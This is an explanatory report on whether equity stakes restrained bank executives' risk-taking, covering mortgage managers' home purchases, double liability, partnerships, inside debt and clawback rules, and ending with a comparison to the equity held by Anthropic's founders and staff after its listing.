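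| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers did not sell early, and they bought more than the other groups did. In 2005, after adjustment for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts and 3.7 more than the lawyers. The difference from the analysts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference from the lawyers could be, as could the differences from both groups in 2004 and 2006. The figures are strong evidence that the managers were no more cautious than other people, and weaker evidence that they were more optimistic.

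The gap between the managers' and analysts' home buying was larger where prices rose faster. Between 2000 and 2006, house prices rose by more than 170% in Los Angeles and about 110% in New York. In 2004 and 2005, managers who owned homes in Southern California bought second or more expensive homes at a yearly rate 21.8 per 100 homeowners higher than that of analysts there. In New York, the difference was 5.5 per 100. The Southern California comparison includes only 52 people.

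Cheng and his co-authors also checked whether the managers had made money in other ways, such as buying early and selling near the peak. They compared each person's returns from 2000 to 2010 with what that person would have earned by keeping the homes owned at the start and never trading. All three groups would have done better not to trade. Trading lowered the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than it lowered the analysts'. The calculation assumes everyone bought with cash, so it probably understates the difference.

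The 161 managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse with their homes than the 239 who worked for investors. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most in the crisis, such as Lehman and Countrywide, also did worse than those at the firms whose shares held up best. Both findings are evidence against the common suspicion that the bankers who sold these securities knew how bad they were.

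### Why a house reveals more than a share

An executive who expects trouble may still keep company shares because of vesting rules, fear of prosecution, loyalty to the company or a belief that the gamble is worth taking.

A trader who expected a crash could have kept selling mortgage securities to earn his bonus, but he had no such incentive to put his own money into a second home. If the managers had foreseen the crash and carried on because others would bear the losses, they should have been more cautious when buying homes for themselves than they were at work.

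People also buy homes to live in and to show off, though, and the managers had more money to spend. Among those who bought, the average income on mortgage applications rose from $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But a manager who expected housing to crash should also have expected to lose their bonus, and so should have bought a cheaper home relative to their current income. Instead, the average home price rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, an increase similar to the analysts'. The income data is patchy and probably leaves out some pay.

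Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers planned to leave the losses to their mortgage lenders. The typical manager borrowed about 80% of a home's price throughout, as the analysts did, and was no more likely to buy in states where a lender cannot easily pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

In 2007 and 2008 the managers sold somewhat more homes than the analysts. The extra selling came mainly from people who had lost their jobs, according to the study's online appendix. Among people who lost their jobs, the managers sold 11.5 more homes a year per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, compared with 1.2 more among those who kept their jobs. This looks more like people who had bought more than they could afford without the bonus than people who had belatedly foreseen the crash.

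The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, so they could not rule out that some managers had bet against housing. Such bets were difficult and expensive at the time, and they would have made little sense for a manager who was also buying a second home.

### Bad loans and falling prices

In their summary for general readers, Cheng, Raina and Xiong say their findings do not contradict the evidence that bad incentives led lenders to relax their standards for subprime borrowers, meaning people with poor credit. Marginal Revolution's blog post about the study, *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs* (2014), therefore goes too far by ending its title with "not moral hazard". Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the cost.

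The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their decisions about their own homes show what they thought about house prices in general. In *What the Bankers Knew*, from the Tuck School of Business, Cheng suggests that bankers may have known about problems with subprime securities without expecting the wider market to collapse.

These two beliefs are consistent, because lenders lose little on bad loans while house prices are rising. If a borrower stops paying a $200,000 loan and the house sells for $220,000, the lender gets the money back, apart from costs. If the house sells for $160,000, the lender loses $40,000. Someone who knew that many borrowers could not pay, but expected prices to keep rising, would have thought that the loans were shoddy but the bank was safe.

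The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" in the years before the collapse. Lawsuits later revealed e-mails in which bankers called mortgage securities garbage. Those e-mails show that some people knew about bad products, but not that the writers expected house prices to fall across the country, let alone their employers to fail.

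The e-mails also do not show what the chief executives knew. Cheng and colleagues point out that they mostly came from the people who put together and priced the securities, and rarely from top executives. A chief executive may have the largest stake in the bank and still be among the last to hear of a problem. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, learned relatively late about the huge position that his traders had built up and that led to the bank's "London Whale" losses in 2012.

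Some senior people seem to have been sincerely confident. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, of the AIG division that insured mortgage securities, told investors he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which the division would lose a dollar on that insurance. He had reasons to reassure investors, so his remark is weaker evidence of what he believed than buying a house would be.

### Chief executives who kept their options

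Researchers have tried to measure chief executives' optimism by when they exercise their share options. Someone whose job and savings depend on one company should usually exercise an option once the share price is well above the exercise price, then sell the shares and diversify. An executive who holds the option instead probably expects the price to keep rising.

*CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis* (Lin, 2016) uses a measure of this kind to study listed American banks from 1994 to 2009. Outside the crisis years, banks with overconfident chief executives increased their real estate lending by about 18% a year, 11 percentage points more than other banks. Their ratio of borrowing to market value also grew faster. In the crisis years (1998 and 2007 to 2009), 10.4% of the banks with overconfident chief executives failed, compared with 4.2% of the others.

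*Expectations and Bank Lending* (Ma, Paligorova and Peydró, 2021) summarizes a similar finding by Yueran Ma. She used bank CEOs' holdings of shares and options to gauge their optimism, and found that banks with more optimistic CEOs increased their lending faster during the credit boom.

These results count against the ownership argument, because the chief executives researchers call overconfident are those who chose to keep equity they could have sold. Their banks grew faster and failed more often. But this measure has the same weakness as the dollar value of a stake. It depends on a rise in the share price, which risky lending may already have caused. Some executives may also have kept options for reasons other than optimism, such as not wanting to alarm investors.

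Evidence that does not rely on the executives' holdings also suggests that they did not expect the losses. In *Managerial Beliefs and Banking Behavior*, Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2023) inferred managers' beliefs from how much money banks set aside for bad loans. They found that optimism was widespread before the crisis and that optimistic managers lent more, borrowed more and held riskier assets. However, setting aside less also raises a bank's reported profit, so a manager might do it without being optimistic.

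Losses did not reliably remove overconfident chief executives from banks. Taleb and Sandis expect people who misjudge risks to drop out once they bear the consequences, and banks with overconfident chief executives did replace them more often during the crises, 26% of the time against 16%. But Lin reports that banks with an overconfident chief executive before the 1998 crisis were still likely to have one before the 2007 crisis. Lin thinks some banks have an aggressive culture and keep hiring such people.

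### Four states of mind

Whether a stake could have made these executives careful depends on more than whether they knew about the risk. An executive might not see a risk at all. Another might see it but think it very unlikely, as a banker might who knew that house prices could fall everywhere at once but put the chance at one in a thousand. A third might estimate the risk correctly and accept it because the rewards were good enough. A fourth might suspect a problem and avoid finding out, for instance by not asking for the report that would confirm it.

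Each would probably treat the stake differently:

| State of mind | Holding | Selling | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not see the risk | Keeps shares and may buy more | Only to diversify or to spend | No reason to hedge against a collapse |
| Sees it and thinks it small | Keeps most shares | Sells more as bad news arrives | Hedges if protection is cheap |
| Sees it and accepts it | Keeps only as much as the gamble justifies | Sells early and steadily while prices are high | Hedges if the rules allow and investors won't notice |
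| Avoids finding out | Keeps shares | Only to diversify, until the trouble is undeniable | Doesn't hedge, because that means asking how bad things could get |

Most bank chiefs kept their shares in 2007 and 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence of hedging. This is consistent with executives who saw no danger, thought it small or avoided finding out. The unusual selling in 2006 at the banks most exposed to housing suggests that some insiders saw at least part of the risk. Executives at a hundred banks, or even at one, need not have shared the same view of it.

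Researchers cannot use trading records to distinguish an executive who sees no risk from one who avoids looking for it, since both keep their shares without hedging. They would need to know whether the executive asked for bad-case estimates and what happened to the people who brought them.

A larger stake may deter an executive who knowingly accepts a risk, if he or she has little other wealth. It won't deter one who sees no risk, and it could make the truth more unpleasant for one who is avoiding it.

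### Was it an honest mistake?

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen make the broadest case for mistaken beliefs as an explanation. They present 12 facts about the mortgage market that they say refute the popular story that financial insiders deceived uninformed borrowers and investors. They argue that borrowers and investors made logical decisions based on beliefs about house prices that turned out to be far too optimistic.

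Long-run evidence on bank shares supports part of this. In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, Baron and Xiong studied 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. Rapid growth in bank lending made a crash in bank shares more likely, so investors should have demanded higher returns for holding them, but they got lower returns. After the largest credit booms, bank shares were likely to earn about 37% less than a safe investment over the next three years.

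That is hard to explain if shareholders were knowingly shifting risk onto lenders. In the example of risk-shifting, the gamble makes shareholders money on average. Investors who understood the gamble would not pay so much for bank shares that they could expect to lose money. Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders were overoptimistic and neglected the risk of a crash. If so, a chief executive who thought like a typical shareholder would have neglected that risk too.

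Falato and colleagues found that lending standards depended on a bank's ownership and its chief executive's time horizon. If everyone had made the same mistake about house prices, as Foote and his co-authors argue, it is not obvious why standards would have differed in this way. Chief executives with short horizons may also have been more optimistic, but incentives are the simpler explanation.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, makes a different objection. It argues that home buyers were betting several times their wealth in a market where they had no chance of being the best-informed party, and that the fact that professional investors were also wrong does not excuse the regulators who let this happen.

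Foote and colleagues think that the structure of the mortgage market and financial innovation explain these beliefs no better than they explain the Dutch tulip bubble 400 years ago. Lenders' recent experiences may explain more. Carvalho, Gao and Ma (2022), in *Loan Spreads and Credit Cycles*, conclude that these experiences shape what lenders believe about property values, and that this affects the interest they charge. The effect appears only when borrowers own real estate and property values are especially uncertain. A banker who has recently seen prices rise may therefore charge too little interest without intending to gamble.

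### When a stake affects judgement

An executive's stake may influence what they believe about the company, a possibility the ownership argument leaves out. Someone with most of their fortune in one company strongly wants to think it is safe, and may believe so for that reason. In the economist Roland Bénabou's theory of groupthink, as Cheng and colleagues summarize it, wishful thinking spreads among coworkers and leads to collective willful blindness.

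Whether a larger stake makes people more likely to avoid bad news depends on what they can do with it. An executive who can sell the shares or change the bank's strategy gains a lot from hearing it early. An employee who has no say in strategy and can't sell for five years may gain nothing from it but worry. Locking up shares makes it more likely that people still hold them when losses come, but it may also give some of them less reason to look for the danger.

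There is some direct evidence that pay can change beliefs. Cheng, Raina and Xiong cite a field experiment by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper in which badly designed incentives distorted the judgement of loan officers at commercial banks. But loan officers are in a very different position from chief executives with hundreds of millions of dollars in stock, so the experiment is better evidence that pay can distort judgement than that this effect drove the crisis.

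Optimists may also end up with the largest stakes. Suppose a bank can hire someone for $1 million in cash or for $800,000 in shares at the current price. A candidate who thinks the shares are worth 40% more than the market does values them at $1.12 million and takes the shares. A more skeptical candidate wants the cash. The bank saves $200,000 by hiring the optimist, who then holds a large stake and sees little danger. Cheng, Raina and Xiong suggest that firms may prefer overoptimistic people because they are cheaper to motivate.

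The studies of bank chiefs do not show whether owning equity made people optimistic or optimistic people kept equity. The difference may not matter much for predicting how a bank will behave. In either case, the size of a voluntary stake partly reflects the owner's confidence, so a stake that an outsider takes as a sign of caution could indicate the opposite.

### Paying for better information

Defenders of the ownership argument can reasonably reply that people with more to lose should spend more on finding out whether they will lose it. If a bank has a 2% chance of failing in a given year from a danger its chief executive could discover and remove, doing so is worth an average of $10 million to a chief executive with a $500 million stake and $100,000 to one with a $5 million stake. The one with the larger stake should be much keener to hire good risk managers and listen to them.

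The reply is probably right about motive, but the mortgage managers had a strong motive too. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, so owners have every reason to make an informed decision, which is partly why Cheng and colleagues chose to study homes. The managers worked with mortgage data for a living, yet they bought at the top of the market and did worse on their homes than analysts who followed other industries.

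One reason may be that the information was not available. Rare events leave few records, and Cheng and his co-authors acknowledge that managers might not have recognized the bubble even if they had carefully used everything they knew. Michael Lewis, who wrote *The Big Short*, reported that prominent traders did not believe house prices could fall everywhere in the country at once. A chief executive who asked for more research might have received more evidence for that belief.

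The person with the stake also has to get the information. The owner of a small-town bank may know most of its large borrowers, which could be one reason why managers with most of their wealth in such banks ran them more safely. The head of Citigroup had to rely for such information on thousands of people whose pay depended on doing more business.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong therefore doubt that making executives hold more restricted stock would be enough to prevent another crisis. People with well-designed incentives can still make bad decisions if their beliefs are wrong.

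Regulators can instead require banks to think about bad outcomes, whatever their executives own. The largest American banks now give the Federal Reserve yearly forecasts of local house prices, both for normal conditions and for a severe recession. Ma and colleagues compared these forecasts with the banks' lending to businesses from 2014 to 2019. Firms whose banks were more pessimistic about a severe recession borrowed less. Annual loan growth was 3.3 percentage points lower at the pessimistic end of the middle half of forecasts than at the optimistic end. Forecasts for normal conditions were not clearly linked to lending. When the pandemic began in 2020, banks that had been more pessimistic about a severe recession had somewhat fewer overdue loans.

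## Owners who stood to lose more than their shares

From the early nineteenth century until the 1930s, the owners of most American banks could lose more than their shares were worth. When a bank failed, its shareholders had to help repay the depositors out of their own savings. If bearing losses makes people careful, these owners had more reason to be careful than Cayne or Fuld did.

### A second loss after the first

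Banking historians call ordinary limited liability "single liability." Under double liability, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and then have to pay up to another $100 toward the bank's unpaid debts. Under unlimited liability, creditors could pursue everything the owner had.

Congress imposed double liability on all national banks when it created them in the 1860s, and many states did the same for the banks they regulated. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) quotes Senator Sherman, an architect of the national system, who saw the rule as a way to "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations".

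The earlier example of risk-shifting shows why it might work. The safe plan left the bank's shareholders with $6 billion, while the gamble was equally likely to leave them with $14 billion, or with nothing and the lenders $6 billion short. Now suppose the shareholders must pay up to K billion dollars of that shortfall. For any K up to 6, the gamble is worth

(14 − K) ÷ 2

to them on average, which is less than the $6 billion from the safe plan whenever K is more than 2. At American banks in the late 1920s, the face value of the shares was about half of the shareholders' money on the books. If the example bank had started with $5 billion of shareholders' money, K would be 2.5, and the gamble would be worth $5.75 billion. The shareholders would narrowly prefer the safe plan.

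Double liability can also reverse the effect of a larger stake. With single liability, executives with larger stakes gained more by gambling. With double liability and K at 2.5, an executive who owns 10% of the bank loses $25 million on average by gambling, and one who owns 0.1% loses $250,000. A larger stake then gives an executive a stronger reason to refuse the gamble, as the ownership argument predicts.

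Owners who sold their shares after a bank got into trouble remained liable. In some states, a seller stayed liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay, even if the bank was still open at the time of the sale. Bank managers and directors usually owned a lot of stock, so they were liable too.

### Neighboring states in the Great Depression

By 1928 most states, but not all, had double liability. Aldunate and his co-authors followed about 4,200 state-regulated banks from the end of that year to February 1933. They paired six single-liability states, including Missouri and New Jersey, with double-liability neighbors. They split some states so that both sides of a pair belonged to the same Federal Reserve district, and kept only banks of similar size. National banks had double liability everywhere, so the researchers used those banks' failure rates to choose neighbors that the Depression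 had hit about equally hard.

The researchers counted a bank as troubled if it closed, even temporarily, if another bank took it over, or if it had to raise new capital to cover losses. About 29% of the banks with double liability got into trouble. The rate was 8.4 percentage points higher for banks with single liability, and it was higher in all eight pairs. When they also subtracted the difference between national banks in the same states, the estimate grew but became less precise, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

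This design has an advantage over studies of bank capital. More capital makes a bank safer both by absorbing losses and by giving the owners more to lose. Double liability brought in extra money only after a bank had failed, too late to absorb the losses that caused the failure, so any reduction in failures had to come from how people behaved.

Double liability may have worked by reassuring depositors, though, rather than by changing how bankers behaved. Depositors had no federal insurance until 1934, so the extra protection gave them less reason to panic, and a panic can bring down even a bank that has lent carefully.

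*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) compares national banks with state banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System. In New York both kinds had double liability, but in New Jersey only the national banks did. During the Depression, banks with single liability lost an extra 2.75% of their deposits every six months, an amount about equal to the median bank's loss.

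Anderson and her co-authors found no sign that double liability made banks safer between the end of 1925 and June 1929. Banks with double liability held no more capital or cash relative to their assets than other banks did, and if anything slightly less. The researchers suggest that two effects canceled out: owners had more to lose, but depositors had less reason to watch the bank and withdraw their money at signs of trouble, so bankers faced less pressure from them.

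Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in borrowing or cash before the crash, so the two teams disagree mostly about how to interpret this. Aldunate and colleagues think the banks with single liability had made riskier loans, which the published accounts would not reveal, or had started gambling after their first losses. They take the withdrawals as a sign that those banks were in worse shape. Both explanations are plausible, and runs probably caused some of the extra failures. But cash and capital ratios are a weak test of reckless lending, so Anderson and colleagues' result is not strong evidence that double liability had no effect on risk.

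Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, studied 84 banks in California, Illinois and Missouri from 1900 to 1915. Banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and their assets were less volatile in value. They were also less likely to buy more risky assets as their net worth fell. This last result is especially useful because owners with limited liability should be most tempted to gamble when they have little left to lose. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* reports that, from 1878 to 1912, banks whose shareholders had more liability also took less risk.

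The evidence from crises is less consistent. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. States with single liability had more bank failures than others in normal years but fewer in banking crises, particularly in 1930. That contradicts the comparison of neighboring states, perhaps because Grossman compared averages for whole states. Before Aldunate and colleagues matched banks by size, the double-liability banks in their sample were four times as large on average, and small banks failed much more often in the Depression. A study by Calomiris and Wilson of about 40 New York City banks is harder to reconcile with the neighboring-state results, because the banks with limited liability had less volatile assets from 1929 to 1933.

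Owners can also undo some of the benefit of greater liability by having their bank borrow more. The economic historian Howard Bodenhorn found that early American banks increased their leverage after states made shareholders liable for more. Lenders will offer a bank better terms if they expect its shareholders to pay when it fails. A bank that makes safer loans but takes on more debt may be no safer overall.

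### Bankers who married after the law changed

Comparing bankers who worked under the same banking laws but had different amounts to lose would avoid many of these problems. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) makes such a comparison using changes in New England's marriage laws. Under the old rules, much of what a woman brought to a marriage became her husband's, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers could therefore run similar banks and own the same number of shares, but only the one who married under the old rules risked his wife's inheritance.

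Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married after such a law had higher leverage and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks were slower to admit losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Bankers who married later were also younger on average, and young men may take more risks whatever the law. But youth alone would not explain why the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, unless young bankers who married into money were also more reckless than other young bankers.

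This is the best evidence for the idea behind the ownership argument. It concerns managers, not passive shareholders, and it covers the loans they made, so a panic among depositors cannot explain all of it. But these bankers were careful because creditors could reach their wealth outside the bank. Cayne and Fuld had taken hundreds of millions of dollars out of their banks, and the banks' creditors had no general claim on that money.

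During the Depression, shareholders in failed banks received demands for money under double liability when they could least afford to pay, and many of them had played no part in running the banks. They organized politically against the rule, and most of the United States dropped it soon after the government began to insure deposits. Extra liability lasted longer in Britain. An LSE summary of a 2024 paper by David Bogle and colleagues says that British insurers cut their shareholders' liability as they grew, because customers came to trust a company's size instead. The researchers suspect that the same happened at British banks, which ended the last of their shareholders' extra liability in the mid-1950s.

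### When investment banks stopped being partnerships

Wall Street's investment banks kept unlimited liability much longer than ordinary banks, because most were partnerships. The New York Stock Exchange did not admit publicly traded corporations as members until 1970. When Bear Stearns announced in 1985 that it would sell shares to the public, one analyst told the New York Times that he hated to see it. "Partnerships are managed more prudently than public companies," he said, because the partners' own money was at stake.

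*Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital* (Diao, Golubov and Pandes, 2026) tested this view using the banks' underwriting business. An investment bank that underwrites a share issue usually buys the shares from the company at a fixed price and resells them to investors. If investors will not pay that price, the bank takes the loss, and in a partnership the partners could have to cover it from their personal wealth. A young company with no profits is hard to value, so it is a riskier client.

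Diao and his co-authors compared the clients each bank took on in the four years before it gave up unlimited liability with those it took on in the four years after. They then subtracted the change at similar-sized rivals whose legal form stayed the same.

| Measure | Change after the bank gained limited liability | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly listed clients that were less than eight years old | 13 percentage points higher | 45.5% |
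| Newly listed clients in technology | 11 points higher | About 50% |
| Listed clients with lower profits than the bank's typical earlier client | 14 to 15 points higher | About 50% |
| Underpricing of newly listed shares | 9.5 points higher | 17.4% |

Underpricing is the gap between the price at which a bank sells new shares and the higher price at which they start to trade. It tends to be larger when the company's value is uncertain. The average credit rating of the companies whose bonds the banks sold also fell by about one notch.

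Diao and colleagues found no sign that the banks had started to check their clients less thoroughly when they took on riskier ones. The banks took as long as before to prepare each share issue, and their clients were no more likely to do badly or lose their stock market listing afterwards. The extra risk may even have helped the economy, since young companies need someone to sell their shares. But existing clients that had used the banks to sell shares lost about 0.7% of their market value when their bank announced the change, and they later invested less.

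The main results come from only six banks, including Bear Stearns, Salomon Brothers and Goldman Sachs. The banks also chose when to convert, and a bank that planned to take riskier clients might have sought limited liability first. Diao and colleagues therefore do not claim that the legal change caused the shift, though they note that most of the banks converted to raise capital for trading and not because of their underwriting. The pattern did not appear at banks that went public without any change in their owners' liability, so a stock market listing alone does not explain it.

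Unlimited liability can also weaken a bank, because partners who fear for their own fortunes may leave. Goldman Sachs lost heavily on bonds in 1994, and several partners then withdrew their capital. Diao and colleagues say this largely explains why the firm converted to a limited-liability partnership. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* dates the end of unlimited liability at Goldman to 1999, the year the firm sold shares to the public.

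### Pay that behaves like a loan to the bank

Few modern executives would accept unlimited liability, but many have something to lose besides their shares. Large companies often promise their executives pensions and deferred pay, usually without setting money aside to guarantee them. If the company goes bankrupt, the executives share whatever is left with its other unsecured creditors. Finance researchers call these promises inside debt.

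Alex Edmans and Qi Liu developed the theory in 2011. An executive's shares are worth nothing in any bankruptcy, so they give the executive no reason to prefer a milder one, but a pension is worth more if the company has more left to pay its creditors. Suppose an executive with a $10 million pension runs a bank that is about to fail. If the bank fails now, its creditors will get 90 cents on the dollar, so the executive can expect $9 million. If it gambles and loses, they will get 20 cents and the executive only $2 million.

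The size of the pension needed to offset an executive's gain from shares depends on which debts the bank repays first. In the example with $95 billion of debts, an executive with 0.1% of the shares gained $1 million on average from the gamble. When the gamble failed, the lenders lost about 6% of what the bank owed them. If a pension lost the same 6%, it would have to be about $32 million to cancel the gain from the shares. But if $85 billion of the debts are deposits, which the bank has to repay first, the failed bank has only $4 billion left for the other $10 billion of debts. A pension then loses 60% of its value, so $3.3 million is enough. These figures assume that the executive cares only about the average result.

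The evidence from the crisis fits the theory. Van Bekkum's *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (2016), which covers chief executives and chief financial officers at large and small American banks, found that banks whose executives had more debt-like pay at the end of 2006 were less risky from 2007 to 2009. Bennett, Güntay and Ünal's *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (2012) found that banks were less likely to default and performed better if their chief executives had held more debt-like pay relative to their equity in 2006.

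Bennett and colleagues measured debt-like pay relative to equity, so a chief executive could have a low ratio because of a small pension or a large equity stake. Their result therefore partly repeats Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding that banks did worse when their chief executives had more equity. Pensions were also not assigned at random. A bank with a traditional pension plan may be cautious in other ways, and an executive who has stayed long enough to earn a large pension may be a cautious person.

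Debt-like pay such as a pension restrains executives only while it depends on the company, and executives can also weaken that link. Some deferred pay plans let them choose how the money is invested. *Abandon ship*, a study of American public companies in general, presents a model in which managers have a reason to move this money out of their own company's stock in bad times. The data fit the model, and the managers who did this also took more risk.

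### Making executives wait, or pay back

Most reforms proposed after 2008 would make executives hold their stakes longer or give back money they had already received. Bhagat and Bolton wanted bank executives to keep their shares and options until two to four years after leaving. That would stop a chief executive from selling before a hidden danger became known, but not from taking a gamble that makes money for shareholders on average, whether or not those shareholders can sell.

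The effect of deferring an executive's pay depends on what the bank holds back. Deferred shares still reward a gamble that succeeds. A fixed amount of deferred cash is more like debt, because the executive gains nothing from a rising share price and may lose the money if the bank fails. The Squam Lake report of 2010, by a group of financial economists, recommended holding back a fixed amount for this reason.

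A clawback is the nearest modern equivalent of double liability because it can recover money the executive has already taken home. But it usually covers only bonuses and other incentive pay. Fuld's bonuses between 2000 and 2008 came to about $62 million, so clawing back all of them would have recovered about an eighth of what he took out.

In the United States, section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risk-taking at financial institutions. They proposed a rule in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016. The 2016 version would have made senior executives at the largest banks wait four years for at least 60% of their incentive pay, and let banks claw back that pay for seven years after it vested. Several agencies revived the proposal in 2024, but the Federal Reserve did not join them. None of the proposals has become a binding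 rule.

Stock exchanges introduced a narrower clawback in 2023, on the orders of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Listed companies must now recover incentive pay from executives if they overpaid because of errors in the accounts. The rule does not require a bank to recover pay from executives who took terrible risks if it accounted for those risks correctly.

Britain's regulators went much further after the crisis. They made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses and required banks to be able to claw bonuses back for at least seven years. In October 2025 they cut the longest wait to four years, partly to help British banks compete for staff.

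The effect of such rules is hard to isolate because they arrived alongside higher capital requirements and applied to nearly all large banks in a country at once. Kolasinski and Yang found that firms had more subprime exposure when their chief executives could sell their shares sooner, which is indirect evidence for longer waiting periods. Aldunate and colleagues think their results support both deferral and clawbacks. The results seem to support clawbacks better, since a shareholder with double liability had to hand over money he already had, while an executive who loses deferred pay only fails to receive it. Anderson and colleagues warn that creditors who feel safer may stop monitoring the bank, a concern that applies to any rule that moves losses from creditors to shareholders or managers.

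### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $200 billion of assets when it failed on March 10, 2023. It had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When customers found out, they withdrew $42 billion in one day.

The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank had tied its senior managers' pay to short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk. The bank had also removed hedges against rising interest rates, which helped its short-term profits. Thirteen years earlier, section 956 had required regulators to prevent similar pay arrangements.

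Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sold about $3.6 million of shares less than two weeks before the bank failed. He had arranged the sale in January under a plan that fixed the trades in advance, so the sale is poor evidence that he saw the run coming. Shareholders lost their investment, while the government protected all depositors, including those with balances far above the insurance limit.

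In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors, accusing them of mismanagement. Lawsuits like this are one of the few ways left to recover money from executives personally after a bank fails. Unlike double liability, they require proof of misconduct, and the executives' liability insurance often covers part of the cost.

### Which stakes restrained risk

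How an equity stake affects risk-taking depends most on whether the holder keeps losing money after the shares are worthless and whether the holder can get out before the losses come.

| Type of stake | What the holder loses if the company fails | Way out before a failure | Link with risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares and options | Their value, however large the company's losses | Sell | Little sign of more caution at heavily indebted banks |
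| Shares with double liability | Their value, plus up to their face value in cash | Sell early, before any trouble | Fewer failures among neighboring banks in the Depression; mixed results elsewhere |
| A partnership with unlimited liability | Potentially everything the partner owns | Withdraw capital and leave | Safer underwriting clients at six banks |
| Pensions and deferred cash | More of their value in a worse failure | Take the money early or move it to other investments | Less risk at banks in 2007–2009 |
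| Shares locked until after the holder leaves | Their value, however large the company's losses | Leave and wait | Only indirect evidence |

The evidence that equity stakes made holders cautious is strongest for stakes that made them share in creditors' losses. Holders of locked-up ordinary shares cannot sell them, but they can still lose no more than the shares are worth. For a stake to limit risk-taking, the holder must also be able to change what the company does. The New England managers decided which loans to make, but many of the shareholders who had to pay in the Depression had made none of the decisions.

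Even with unlimited liability, owners may be unable to pay for all the harm they do, which is the problem Shavell described. If ten partners worth $50 million each run a firm that does $20 billion of damage, they can cover 2.5% of it. Unlimited liability worked best when banks were small enough for their owners' fortunes to cover a large part of the possible losses.

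## What founders and staff of AI companies own, and when they can sell

People at the leading AI companies mostly hold ordinary shares and options, which carry limited liability, as the bank chiefs' holdings did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the clearest comparison with the banks. Before it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, it had to publish a registration statement, which sets out a company's finances, owners and risks.

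### Seven nearly equal stakes

Seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei is its president, and the other five run research, computing or policy work. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the registration statement as showing that each held between 232 million and 244 million shares at the end of September 2026. Those totals include a few million options and other awards that had vested or were about to.

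Lichtenberg estimates that each co-founder owned about 1.4% of Anthropic, counting the shares that staff and lenders could still claim. The company then issued more than a billion new shares, which reduced each stake to about 1.3%. A co-founder therefore gains about $13 for every $1,000 that shareholders gain, close to the $10 for the median bank chief executive in 2006.

The dollar amounts are far larger than at the banks. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, so 240 million shares were worth $19.9 billion. A co-founder with that many shares gains or loses $199 million when the price moves by 1%. For Cayne, the figure was about $11 million.

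Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by November 24. Lee's *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (2026), a Korean analysis of the listing, gives a closing price of $111.78 on December 2. In those eight days each co-founder's stake rose by about $7 billion, more than three times what Cayne and Fuld had held between them.

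Nearly all of this wealth is recent. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, when a 1.4% stake would have been worth about $860 million, slightly less than Fuld's stake at the end of 2006. Twenty months later, a 1.4% stake was worth more than 20 times as much.

The co-founders' other assets are not public, so outsiders cannot say exactly what share of their wealth is in Anthropic, but it must be very large. To have even a tenth of their wealth elsewhere, a co-founder would need about $2.2 billion in other assets.

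An eighth person, Benjamin Mann, has worked at Anthropic since it began, and people often call him a co-founder. He is not in the group that holds the founders' special voting share, and Lichtenberg found no figure for his stake.

### Options priced far below the market

Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other equity awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Many of the other awards are probably restricted stock units, which become shares when they vest. At $83 a share, the options were worth about $144 billion after subtracting the exercise price, and the other awards about $91 billion.

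*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees. That averages $44 million each, but early employees have much more than recent ones. Cameron quotes an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million.

Options usually reward volatility, but that is hardly true of options priced at $2.91 when the share trades at $83. Here is what they would pay if the share price rose or fell by half, next to an option with an exercise price of $83:

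| Share price | Option to buy at $2.91 pays | Option to buy at $83 pays |
|---|---|---|
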